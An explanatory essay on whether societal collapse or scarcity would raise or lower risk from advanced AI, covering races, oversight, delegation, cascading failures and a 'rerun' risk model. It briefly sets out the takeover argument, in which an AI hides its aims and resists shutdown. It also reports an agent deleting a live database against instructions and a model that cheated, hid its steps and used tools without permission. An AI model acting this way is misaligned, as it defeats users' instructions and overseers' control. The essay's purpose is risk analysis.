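# How Societal Collapse and Resource Scarcity Change the Risk from Advanced AI

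## What societal collapse, scarcity and AI risk mean

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work and can act on its own for long periods. Researchers have described several ways such systems might cause a catastrophe, and most of these scenarios take place in a working society, with competing companies and reliable electricity. A war, a pandemic or a ruined harvest could take away much of what AI runs on, and also much of what keeps it under control, such as regulators and the engineers who can switch a system off. It isn't obvious whether the danger from AI would then grow or shrink, and the answer depends a good deal on what one means by collapse, scarcity and risk.

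### Degrees of collapse

Societal collapse is a rapid, severe and lasting loss of a society's institutions, economy and technical capacity, in one region or worldwide. Scholars have not agreed on how to measure it. In his 2005 book *Collapse*, the geographer Jared Diamond defined it as a drastic fall in population or in political, economic or social complexity, over a considerable area and for a long time. *What does collapse mean and should we continue using the term* (2022) objects that such a loose definition gives no repeatable measure.

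Steel, Mintz-Woo and DesRoches (2023), in *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, instead define collapse as a loss of capacity. On their account, a society has collapsed when it lacks the material or organisational means to provide food, housing and security, and this loss harms most of the population and is hard to reverse. A bad government doesn't count as collapse, because a better one could take over the same ministries and power stations. This definition is more useful for AI because compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI needs) and any serious attempt at oversight both depend on a society's capacity.

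Collapses also differ in reach. In *Climate change and the threat to civilization*, Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo (2022) use "local collapse" for the mildest degree, a regional breakdown. They mention the Syrian civil war as a suggested example, and note that the flight of Syrian refugees fed right-wing populism in Europe. So a regional breakdown can unsettle countries that build AI even if it doesn't damage their data centres.

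A global loss of industry is far worse. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied whether such a collapse would end in human extinction, counts a civilisation as collapsed when nearly all of the world's critical systems (industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and effective government) produce little or nothing for more than six months. One could at least check whether this had happened. Steel and colleagues also describe an intermediate state, the "broken world", in which collapse is widespread but some large cities and national governments survive, permanently short of food and water. Some of these cities and governments might still be able to run AI.

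The most extreme degree of collapse is near-extinction. The death toll alone is a poor guide to whether industry survives. If half of humanity died but the infrastructure stayed intact, most of the experts Rodriguez interviewed thought it exceedingly unlikely that every critical system would fail everywhere. Rodriguez judges extinction fairly unlikely even after 99.99% of people have died, and thinks it becomes more likely than not at a point between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. The main reason is that survivors would live in scattered groups, so a drought could kill one group without harming the others. If 8 million people survived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would do so is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. This calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent, which a long global winter would undermine,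 and Rodriguez calls the analysis a first step. Still, it suggests that most collapses would leave people who might one day build AI again. The analysis does not cover whether they would ever regain the industry to do it.

### Scarcity in a working state

Resource scarcity is a shortage of energy, chips, materials, food, money or skilled people severe enough to force choices about who goes without. It differs from collapse because someone can still make those choices. A state with a desperate shortage can still function and decide whether a data centre or a town gets the electricity. Similarly, an AI company short of money can decide whether to cut its safety staff or its next training run.

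Philosophers have imagined how far this could go. Steel and colleagues recount Tim Mulgan's version of the broken world, where industrial states survive and hold "survival lotteries": when food or water runs short, the government kills part of the population by a formula that people consider fair. They also describe Catriona McKinnon's picture of a world 5°C warmer, in which self-preservation overwhelms social norms and people can no longer pursue justice together. These are thought experiments, not evidence of what would happen. But they differ on whether people under extreme shortage can still follow rules that require sacrifice, and that question matters for AI.

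Scarcity can also lead to societal collapse. Steel and colleagues describe how a food shortage can set off political conflict, which leads governments to ban food exports or go to war. These actions spread the shortage and can end in collapse. A shortage of advanced chips does not lead to famine as directly, but it still affects AI.

### How AI could cause a catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. AI could in principle cause one, or a somewhat lesser disaster, through misuse or accident, by taking control, or by slowly replacing human decision-making. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the subject in much the same way.

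Misuse means that people use AI to do harm on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers took an AI system for designing medicines and changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents. An attacker would still have to turn a design into a weapon, however, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it remains difficult to judge how far material barriers still hold attackers back.

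In an accident, nobody intends the harm. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites a case from July 2025, when an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) deleted a company's live database although the user had asked it to pause changes to the code. That loss was small, but the same kind of error in a power grid or a hospital network could set off further failures. Hendrycks and colleagues also include leaks and thefts of dangerous systems from the organisations that build them, and compare the carelessness involved to the carelessness that led to Chernobyl and the loss of the Challenger space shuttle.

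AI takeover, where AI systems gain control of society against human wishes, would be a failure of alignment, the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. The argument is roughly that developers cannot write down exactly what they want, so they train a system on some measurable stand-in, and the system learns to pursue the stand-in. Money, computers and freedom from being switched off help with almost any goal, so a capable enough system would have a reason to seek them. If it also understood that people would correct it, it would have a reason to hide what it was doing until they no longer could. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that existing systems lacked the capabilities for such a loss of control. Some of the behaviours in this argument have appeared in milder form. In September 2026 the Polish broadcaster TVN24, in *Już nie moda, a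 trend. Ponad miliard tygodniowo*, reported that OpenAI had dropped the launch of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which strayed too often from its instructions, tended to cheat, did not always disclose its steps and sometimes used risky outside tools without asking permission.

People could gradually lose influence even if every AI system obeyed them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe companies that automate work because their rivals do, and armies that let machines make decisions because people are too slow. Each step makes sense to whoever takes it. After enough of these steps, people depend on systems they no longer understand well enough to overrule, and it would be hard to say exactly when they lost control.

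Collapse may raise some of these risks and lower others. The gradual route needs a busy economy with a lot of work to hand over to AI, while misuse can happen with one capable model and one determined group.

### Comparing a collapsed society with a stable one

Collapse makes AI more dangerous if an AI catastrophe would be more likely in a society that collapsed than in the same society if it stayed stable. Collapse is then an existential risk factor, a term from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. The reference entry *Existential risk factor* defines it as something that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe. If collapse would make an AI catastrophe less likely, it is what the entry calls a security factor. The same distinction applies to scarcity.

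The comparison has to be between the same society with and without a collapse. A great-power war might cause both a collapse and a reckless race to build military AI, and anyone who only compared collapsed societies with stable ones would wrongly attribute the race's effects to the collapse. The influence can also run from AI to collapse, since Hendrycks and colleagues warn that severe misuse of AI could destabilise society.

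A low *c* also doesn't prove that a collapse is safe. A collapse that killed everyone would reduce the later risk from AI to zero. According to the entry *Civilizational collapse*, a collapse from which humanity never recovers is already an existential catastrophe in Ord's scheme, with or without AI.

How long the risk lasts also matters. *What is existential security* points out that even a very low yearly risk, if it stays constant, makes catastrophe practically certain eventually. The yearly risk and the total risk can therefore move in opposite directions, as some invented numbers illustrate.

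Suppose that a stable society needs 20 years after advanced AI arrives to learn to control it reliably, and that the chance of catastrophe is 1% in each of those years and negligible afterwards. The total risk is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Now suppose that society collapses just as advanced AI arrives. Compute is scarce, AI systems are fewer and weaker, and the yearly risk falls by half, to 0.5%. But the safety laboratories have closed and nobody inspects AI systems, so learning to control AI takes 60 years. The total risk is then 1 − 0.995⁶⁰, or about 26%. It is higher than in the stable society because the yearly risk is half as large but lasts three times as long. The two totals would be equal if the collapsed society took about 40 years to learn to control AI.

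A second development of AI can have the same effect. Suppose the stable society is ten years into the 20 it needs when a collapse destroys its AI and everything it has learned about control. For a century there is no AI, and no risk from it. Then the survivors' descendants build it again and need the full 20 years, at a risk of 1% a year. The total risk after the collapse is about 18%. Without the collapse, only ten years would have remained, with a total risk of just under 10%.

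Other numbers reverse the result. If the collapse had cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, the total risk over sixty years would be only about 6%. The arithmetic alone therefore can't show whether a collapse raises or lowers the risk. The arguments that less compute means less risk and that worse oversight means more risk are both incomplete without estimates of how much the risk changes and for how long.

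How much collapse adds to the overall risk from AI also depends on how likely collapse is. To get the amount, multiply the probability of collapse by *c* − *s*. If the probability of collapse is 10%, *c* is 26% and *s* is 18%, collapse adds 0.8 percentage points to the overall risk.

### When the collapse comes

In the invented example, the outcome depended heavily on how far AI had advanced when the collapse happened. A collapse before advanced AI exists mostly postpones the problem, because there are no dangerous systems to lose control of and little knowledge of alignment to forget. The risk then depends on whether the people who eventually develop AI are better or worse placed to do so.

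If society collapses while advanced AI is being developed, powerful systems already exist but methods of controlling them are immature. There are also copies of the systems' model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has a copy and enough compute can run the model. The developers may be short of money or desperate to finish before an enemy does.

If a collapse comes after advanced AI is in wide use, it would strike a society that relies on AI to keep its hospitals and power grids working, so losing the AI would deepen the collapse. If the AI keeps running, much depends on whether it is self-sufficient, meaning that AI and machines could maintain and multiply themselves without human labour. If it stops, a recovering society may have to develop AI again, and some writers call the extra danger this brings "Sisyphus risk".

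In late 2026 the world is somewhere in the development stage. AI systems match or exceed human scores on some tests, according to the World Internet Conference. Agents complete increasingly long tasks, including some that would take a human expert more than 16 hours, the point beyond which the testing group METR calls its own estimates highly uncertain. But they are still not reliable enough in complicated real work. AI is already widely used. The Chinese news site DoNews, in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, put ChatGPT's weekly users above 1.2 billion in December 2026. In a McKinsey survey cited by the World Internet Conference, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function.

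### Why the evidence is indirect

Nobody has observed advanced AI in a collapsed society. Even for stable societies, Bengio and colleagues say, the evidence on risks from future AI comes from modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. Steel and colleagues note that the collapses historians and archaeologists have studied were all local, so any account of how local collapses might spread across the world is partly speculation. Forecasting does not make up for this missing evidence. *A critique of The Precipice* argues that dangers without precedent offer only indirect data and little feedback to correct a forecaster, and it reports no known evidence that forecasting is useful more than about five years ahead.

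Evidence on how collapse and scarcity change AI risk comes from several kinds of sources. Causal arguments, probability models, analyses of what AI needs to keep running, and forecasts by people who study AI or war are no more reliable than their assumptions. Experiments place real AI agents in invented crises where they run short of resources or face shutdown. Recent wars and shortages are real crises, but the societies affected mostly kept working. Historical collapses were complete, but the technologies that people lost or kept were much simpler than AI.

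## Arguments that a weakened society faces more or less AI risk

Collapse and scarcity can reduce both what AI can do and people's ability to control it, and whether they make AI more dangerous depends largely on which falls further. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a gap between the capabilities of AI and the capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, limit and interrupt what it does. Nobody can calculate this gap, because the two have no common unit, but it is useful for sorting the arguments. Those for a higher risk are mostly about people losing control, while those for a lower risk are mostly about AI losing capability.

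### Rivalry over scarce resources

A shortage may make states and companies less careful with AI because falling behind would hurt them more. Suppose two hostile states run short of energy and chips. Each believes that better AI would help it secure what remains, through stronger weapons or more efficient industry. Safety tests take time and compute that could go into the next model. Both governments might prefer that everyone test carefully, but neither wants to be the only one doing so, so both cut back on testing. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, expect an AI arms race between states or companies to encourage this kind of corner-cutting.

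*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested part of this argument on 338 people recruited online. Each person played a company racing one other company to develop a technology. In every round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, but a setback could then make the winner lose everything. The chance of a setback grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

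People did not play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices, although the two researchers had predicted both. In later, exploratory analyses, the other player mattered most. For players who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe development were roughly 80% higher if the rival had just chosen it.

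The effect of falling behind was less clear, despite the paper's title. When both players had played safe in the previous round, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. But this result was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. For players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people take risks in response to a rival's recklessness than that they do so because they are losing. It also kept the prize and the rules of competition the same throughout, so it can't show that scarcity makes a race worse.

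Scarcity might reduce the number of developers racing to build advanced AI. A state without enough electricity to train a leading model may drop out, and a developer with no remaining rivals has less reason to hurry. The argument that scarcity intensifies the race is therefore strongest when several rivals can still compete, which is more likely early in a shortage than after a collapse.

### War between great powers

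The rivals with the most to spend on AI are great powers, meaning states with worldwide interests and the military strength to defend them. War between them is a standard example of an existential risk factor. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen explain that it could push countries to use weapons of mass destruction or to fund new, more dangerous ones.

AI could be one of those weapons, and the danger begins before any fighting. Governments that expect a war have more reason to rush military AI and find it harder to agree on limits. Once a war starts, commanders who fear defeat may use poorly tested systems, and automation can leave them less time to check whether an alarm is real. After the war, the survivors may be too weak to handle the next disaster, or a victorious regime may use AI surveillance to stay in power permanently. Permanent rule would require one state to win control of the world and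 then suppress every later challenge, so the hurried use of poorly tested weapons seems the more likely route to catastrophe.

International tension also has some protective effects. Rivals build defences, which may also help against accidents, and a divided world is less likely to make the same policy mistake everywhere at once. No one has shown how large these benefits are compared with the loss of cooperation. Forecasters have tried to estimate the effect of a war over Taiwan, but nobody has measured the effect of international tension in general.

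### Institutions that stop checking

A government struggling to feed its population is unlikely to assign many people to inspect AI companies, because its money and attention are both limited. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen recall that during the Covid-19 pandemic, some writers warned of tunnel vision, with less immediate dangers such as climate change and nuclear proliferation being neglected. Oversight of dangerous technology can be poorly funded even in good times. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite Toby Ord's example of the UN's Biological Weapons Convention, which had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

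Sienicki and Sienicki describe what would have to go wrong before a badly aligned system caused an existential catastrophe. Evaluators would have to miss the danger, or managers would have to ignore their findings. Operators would have to give the system enough access to do large-scale harm, perhaps only for convenience. Regulators would have to let it run, and people would have to fail to stop it in time. Finally, society would have to fail to recover. A working safeguard at any of these points might prevent the catastrophe.

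Overstretched institutions could weaken several safeguards together. Evaluators, for example, need to test systems repeatedly, because a system that was safe with restricted access may be dangerous after someone connects it to more powerful tools. Safeguards that look separate may also rely on the same power supply, telephone network or officials. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three safeguards fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three happen together one time in a thousand. But if there is a one-in-fifty chance of a blackout that disables all three, the chance of total failure is at least 20 times as high. Assessing each safeguard separately can therefore underestimate how much a crisis reduces safety.

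One reply is that institutions adapt, as aviation, nuclear power and medicine did when they developed standards and regulators to manage their hazards. Sienicki and Sienicki accept this as a good reason to doubt predictions of catastrophe, though it doesn't show that the adaptation will come in time. Adapting is also harder during a famine than during a boom. A more awkward objection is that collapse can only remove protection that exists. If AI oversight in stable societies prevents very little harm, losing it would add little risk, so the argument that collapse makes AI more dangerous becomes stronger only as oversight improves.

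### Handing decisions to AI

People who are short of staff and time may let AI make decisions they would otherwise make themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how competition between companies, which also worries Hendrycks and colleagues, could lead to this without a crisis. Governments and markets currently serve people partly because they need people's work, and this need disappears as machines take over that work. For instance, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to care whether its citizens are represented.

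A crisis could speed this up. A hospital that has lost half its doctors may let an AI system decide which patients to treat, and then find that it can't go back. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace, which leaves fewer people able to take the work back. Switching the system off then becomes very disruptive. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can keep both the legal right and the physical means to shut a system down and still be unable to manage without it.

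AI could also create scarcity. In the more extreme version of the argument by Kulveit and colleagues, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, until many people can't afford necessities even though the economy as a whole is rich.

The risk that people hand over work and influence to AI depends on AI being cheaper or better than human workers, and a collapse could reverse that. If power stations are in ruins and millions of people are out of work, a clerk may cost less than the electricity and chips needed to replace one. The effect therefore depends on what is scarce. A pandemic that killed skilled workers but left the grid intact would encourage people to delegate to AI, whereas a war that destroyed the grid would mostly force them to do the work themselves. A state that had lost its AI systems would also need its citizens again, which might give them back some influence.

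### Small failures in a fragile society

A strong society can survive an AI failure that would bring down a weak one. Suppose that AI failures black out a whole country once every ten years on average, and a whole continent once every hundred. A society that could survive a national blackout but not a continental one would face a yearly risk of breakdown of about 1%. If the AI stayed the same but war or famine weakened the society so much that a national blackout would also break it, the risk would rise to about 11%.

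*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives the most detailed account of how fragility and AI failures could combine. It contrasts two hypotheses. The decisive hypothesis is that an AI catastrophe would be abrupt and huge in scale. The usual illustration is a superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips, which seizes the world's resources and eliminates people because they might switch it off. The accumulative hypothesis is that AI causes many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's resilience, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

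The hypotheses differ in how the damage starts and spreads. In the decisive case, it comes from a single superintelligence, which can reach almost every part of a connected world and becomes harder to stop as it gains resources. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems each damage some part of the economy, politics or military affairs, and the effects spread along the links between these areas and amplify one another. For example, trading errors can set off automatic responses in a market, and the failure of one power station can overload others. Beyond some threshold, a small further disturbance can tip the whole system into a different state.

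Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, AI-made fakes have ruined public debate, and household devices have become easy targets for hackers. None of these problems is fatal. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. People no longer trust official information, so governments struggle to restore order. With each country busy with its own emergency, international cooperation fails and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

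In this scenario, AI both weakens society and does the final damage. But a society weakened by war or famine could be just as easy to push into collapse, so the argument also applies to collapses that AI did not start.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. This example supports the claim that shocks spread widely, but not that the damage would be permanent, since the world recovered from that disruption. Rodriguez's estimates of survival after extreme population losses also make extinction look unlikely in most collapses. The accumulative hypothesis explains how AI could contribute to a severe collapse more convincingly than it explains why nobody could ever rebuild.

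The argument about cascading failures is also harder to apply to a society that has already collapsed, because failures need connected systems to spread. A failure in a distant data centre can't cut off the water in a poor village that has its own well and no electricity. This kind of fragility is probably greatest in a society that is badly strained but still runs on shared networks.

### How disruption could feed back into AI risk

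An AI failure can also make the next one more likely. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a loop in which a communications failure delays repairs, which makes the failure worse. If the disruption also affects the people who monitor AI systems, other dangerous behaviour may go unnoticed. A slower loop could occur in politics. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that the AI systems that choose what people see on social media can increase polarisation, which makes it harder for legislatures to pass laws on serious dangers. Laws on AI would presumably be among them.

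A loop in which disruption causes more disruption can still die out. If each disruption causes, on average, another half as large, the total is twice the original (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). At 90%, the total is ten times the original, and at 100% or more, the total keeps growing until something else stops it. Nobody has measured this ratio for AI failures. Repair crews and backup systems lower it, so a crisis that removes them could make AI failures much more damaging even if the AI systems themselves don't change.

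Recent work on climate change and "polycrisis", in which several crises interact and worsen one another, makes similar claims. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for "planet-centered" AI, warns that using AI in fields such as climate policy can unintentionally amplify the dynamics of these linked systems. *Expert Assessment* (2025) examines harm to the climate, fresh water and wildlife from building AI into economies and infrastructure, rather than from the electricity and water that AI uses directly. It describes the field as young and lacking an agreed definition of such risks.

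These papers mainly discuss how AI harms the environment. The claim that an environmental crisis would weaken control of AI has to rest on the more general arguments about overstretched institutions. Polycrisis makes those arguments somewhat stronger, because a government that could cope with a drought or a cyberattack alone may be unable to cope with both in the same month.

### Weaker AI with less to act through

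The simplest argument for lower risk is that AI needs money, electricity and chips. A society without them can't train larger models and can run fewer copies of the ones it has. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that intelligence alone doesn't make a system dangerous, because what it can do also depends on its resources, the authority people give it and its connections to other systems.

Scarcity could weaken safeguards, because developers need compute to test and monitor AI systems as well as to build them. A developer without enough compute for both may keep its product and drop the monitoring. Scarcity would also affect new models more than existing ones, since running a trained model usually takes far less compute than training it. A shortage may therefore prevent the training of new models without stopping a dangerous one that already exists.

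Collapse would also take away much of the infrastructure through which AI could act. For example, an AI system couldn't manipulate a stock exchange that had closed, or shut down a power grid that had already failed. Both of Kasirzadeh's hypotheses depend on dense connections within modern infrastructure, so losing those connections should make both kinds of catastrophe harder to bring about.

But even a model that only produces text can act through people who follow its instructions. Someone who wanted to make a biological weapon would need a laboratory and materials, but not a working internet once they had a suitable model on a local computer. The systems that AI still controls after a collapse may also be unusually important. If one AI system schedules all the remaining food deliveries for a city, a fault in it could do more harm than the same fault in a rich city with hundreds of competing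 suppliers.

### Whether a shock makes people careful

A disaster could frighten people into treating AI more cautiously. Accidents prompted many of the safety rules in aviation and nuclear power, which gives this idea some support. But those accidents came from the technology itself, and they happened in countries that could still investigate them and enforce new rules.

A famine or a war gives people no obvious reason to be more careful with AI, and they may even see AI as the quickest way out of the emergency. If a shock destroys the institutions that would write and enforce the rules, fear alone won't replace them. The argument that a disaster would make people more cautious is most plausible when the disaster is limited, AI has clearly caused it, and society otherwise still works.

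### A crash of the AI industry

A financial crash of the AI industry would be a mild form of scarcity, since the data centres would remain but money for AI would suddenly be short. In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) distinguishes a crash confined to the industry, like the bursting of the dot-com bubble in 2000, from one that spreads through the whole economy, like the 2008 financial crisis. Even in the milder case, Ramzanali expects the largest technology companies to stop building data centres, lay off workers, automate more and pause research spending. They might quickly stop supporting research that benefits the public but earns no immediate profit.

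Safety research could suffer for the same reason, although a company trying to win back worried customers might protect it. Independent safety groups would have funding problems too, because some of their donors hold shares in AI companies.

A market crash could increase AI risk by weakening oversight while AI kept improving. In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht expects the core investments in AI progress to survive a crash, but worries about the policy debate. Many experts on advanced AI gained their influence by correctly predicting fast progress. If politicians came to believe that a bubble had burst, they might stop listening to these experts and drop their recommended policies.

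A crash might also affect rivalry between states. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) suggests that China could benefit in the long term. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says that China is less exposed because its policy concentrates on using AI in manufacturing, logistics and public services. If the American government saw its lead shrinking, it might press its companies to develop AI faster, though it might also lack the money to help them.

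The crash could make stricter rules easier to pass, because AI companies would have less money and political influence to resist them. Ramzanali wants the US Congress to prepare measures before the crash, including a new agency to regulate AI and digital markets, and warns that legislators in a rush tend to shelve reforms that take time to work out. Congress could also buy data centres from bankrupt owners and turn them into a public computing service. It would have to do so quickly, because AI chips usually lose their economic value within a few years, according to Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

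A crash could weaken or strengthen oversight, depending on whether lawmakers conclude that AI was overrated or that its makers were reckless. These are predictions about politics, and the sources include no measurements of how past technology crashes affected safety work.

### Which arguments have evidence

The claim that less compute limits AI has the firmest support, because AI cannot run without hardware and electricity. It is much less certain how far this lowers the risk of catastrophe. AI can also clearly do less directly when it has fewer machines to control, but nobody has shown how much of the danger would remain if it could still act through people who help it.

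The argument about rivalry has some experimental support. In an artificial race, people responded to a rival's unsafe choices with unsafe choices of their own, but the experiment did not test the effect of scarcity. The argument about fragility is partly supported by good evidence that failures can spread through connected systems such as power grids, but the claim that a spreading AI failure could lead to a permanent catastrophe rests on a thought experiment.

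The pandemic is an example of a crisis drawing attention away from other dangers, but it provides no measurement of how a crisis affects AI inspections. The history of safety regulation shows that people can learn from accidents, though mostly in stable countries. The argument that scarcity makes people delegate more to AI is the most speculative of the seven arguments, because it isn't clear that AI would still be cheaper than human labour.

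None of this evidence shows whether control or capability would fall faster. A reasonable guess is that control would fall first, because governments and companies can cut inspectors and safety staff within weeks, while existing chips keep working for years. Only a deep collapse would also cut off electricity and spare parts. If so, the risk from AI would be highest in a society that has partly collapsed but can still run its data centres.

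## Models in which civilisation has to develop advanced AI twice

If a collapse is deep enough to shut down the data centres, the survivors' descendants may have to invent AI again, which is a slower danger. The philosopher William MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, set out a simple model of this danger in *Rerunning the Time of Perils*. The "time of perils" is the period in which humanity is able to destroy itself but has not yet made itself safe. MacAskill argues that a war or a pandemic could send a society that had already come through this period back to the start of it. People who study existential risk often assume instead that humanity goes through it once, and either fails or becomes permanently safe.

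Civilisation would have to develop advanced AI twice if a catastrophic setback followed the first time. MacAskill defines such a setback as a catastrophe that returns civilisation to the technology of at least 100 years earlier. A society that had built advanced AI and kept it under control would lose the technology, rebuild its industry over generations and then face the alignment problem again. MacAskill calls the extra existential risk this creates Sisyphus risk, after the figure in Greek myth who must keep rolling the same boulder uphill.

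MacAskill posted the essay as a draft on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2025. It was partly an experiment in using AI for as much of the research and writing as possible, and going from the basic idea to the draft took about a day. The mathematics is easy to check by hand, but most of the input numbers are assumptions, and readers raised several serious objections in the comments.

### The formula for one setback

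The model has three probabilities. The first-run risk, *p*, is the chance of an existential catastrophe before society solves the alignment problem. If society survives that period, *q* is the chance that it later suffers a catastrophic setback. The rerun risk, *p*₂, is the chance of an existential catastrophe when the recovering society develops advanced AI again.

Humanity can then fail in two ways. It can fail in the first run, with probability *p*. Or it can survive the first run (probability 1 − *p*), suffer a setback (*q*) and fail in the rerun (*p*₂). The second way needs all three steps, so their probabilities multiply:

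total risk = *p* + (1 − *p*) · *q* · *p*₂

The second term is the Sisyphus risk. If both attempts to develop advanced AI are equally dangerous and *p* is small, it is roughly *q* times *p*, so a 10% chance of a setback raises the total risk by about a tenth.

For *p*, MacAskill uses Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* of the chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years: about 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. Ord's total, including all other dangers, was about 1 in 6, or 17%. MacAskill supposes that *q* is 10% and that the rerun is as dangerous as the first run. This makes the Sisyphus risk 0.83 × 0.1 × 0.17, or about 1.4%, which raises the total from 17% to about 18.4%.

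That increase is small compared with the uncertainty in Ord's figures. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that each could easily be three times too high or too low, and suggests that even this is overconfident. It also says it is unclear whether Ord's 10% for "unaligned AI" covers only AI systems seizing control or also misuse and a gradual loss of human influence. The Sisyphus risk would be about 0.5% if the total in both runs were a third of Ord's figure, and 2.5% if the total were three times his figure.

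The model makes a bigger difference to dangers that could ruin civilisation but probably wouldn't end it. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord says he did not rate nuclear war higher partly because no known scientific pathway leads from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction. A war could still cause a setback. MacAskill supposes a 5% chance of this after advanced AI arrives, and a rerun risk of 10%. Nuclear war then indirectly adds 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, to existential risk. Adding Ord's direct estimate of 0.1% gives a total of 0.6%, six times his estimate alone.

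The conclusion that nuclear war matters much more than Ord's estimate implies depends heavily on the assumed 5%. If the chance of such a war were 0.5%, the indirect risk would be 0.05%, less than the direct risk. Ord has since judged that nuclear risk is rising, because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a likely new arms race, but hasn't estimated the chance of a war that comes after advanced AI.

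The draft was also inconsistent about when the first run ends. It originally placed the end at "robust existential security", which included reasonably good global governance as well as safe superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). One commenter pointed out that such a secure world would not be very vulnerable to further catastrophes. MacAskill agreed that the first run should end when people have solved alignment, even for superintelligence, which may happen before the world is well governed. He blamed the slip on the AI's tendency to shift concepts during drafting and on his own failure to catch it. He acknowledged that alignment might be only half solved when a catastrophe comes, which a model with a single dividing line can't represent.

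### Whether people would survive and rebuild

The formula assumes that some people survive the setback and that their descendants eventually regain modern technology. Rodriguez gives the more detailed argument for survival. One case is a nuclear war or asteroid impact that kills 90% of people, destroys much of the infrastructure and cools the climate. About 800 million people survive the initial catastrophe, and Rodriguez expects millions of them to starve. But somewhere between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions would live on stored food, then on fishing and forms of farming that don't need warm weather. The cold would last a decade at most, and then traditional farming could resume. Rodriguez considers extinction very unlikely in this case.

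Stored supplies would give the survivors a "grace period" to learn what they need to know. In a milder catastrophe that killed half of humanity and left buildings and roads intact, Rodriguez expects the supplies to last some of the survivors between one and ten years. Many survivors would already know how to grow food, because between 1 and 2 billion people are subsistence farmers. Even if half of them died and only a tenth of the rest kept their land and tools, more than 50 million could still feed themselves.

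Some historical evidence supports the other side. More than 100 well-supplied explorers on the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. Burke and Wills's expedition met a similar end in a part of Australia with much more food. Evidently, fit and well-equipped people who lack local knowledge can starve where others live comfortably. This is a good reason to expect enormous numbers of city dwellers to die, but a weaker reason to expect extinction, since farmers and hunters around the world already have the knowledge that the explorers lacked.

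Repopulating the Earth might take as few as 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of men and women. The greater danger is that all the surviving groups die out, which depends partly on how many groups there are. If Rodriguez's 8 million survivors lived in 80 groups of 100,000 instead of 800 smaller ones, and each group still had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would be 45% instead of 1 in 3,000. Rodriguez doubts that such large groups would be so likely to die out, but is less sure whether small groups would find each other, since fear of infection might keep them apart.

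Survival doesn't guarantee recovery, and Rodriguez's analysis doesn't address whether survivors would recover. MacAskill puts the chance that humanity would regain today's technology at well over 95%, even if 99.9% of people died. In notes to his book *What We Owe the Future*, he puts it below 90% if people have used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. Nobody has seen an industrial civilisation disappear and return, so these estimates are personal judgements.

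Failing to recover would itself be an existential catastrophe. If *R* is the chance of recovery, the second term of the formula becomes (1 − *p*) · *q* · (1 − *R* + *R* · *p*₂). With Ord's 17%, a 10% chance of a setback and *R* at 90%, the added risk is about 2.1% instead of 1.4%. Around 0.8 percentage points of that come from never rebuilding, and the rest from rebuilding and then failing.

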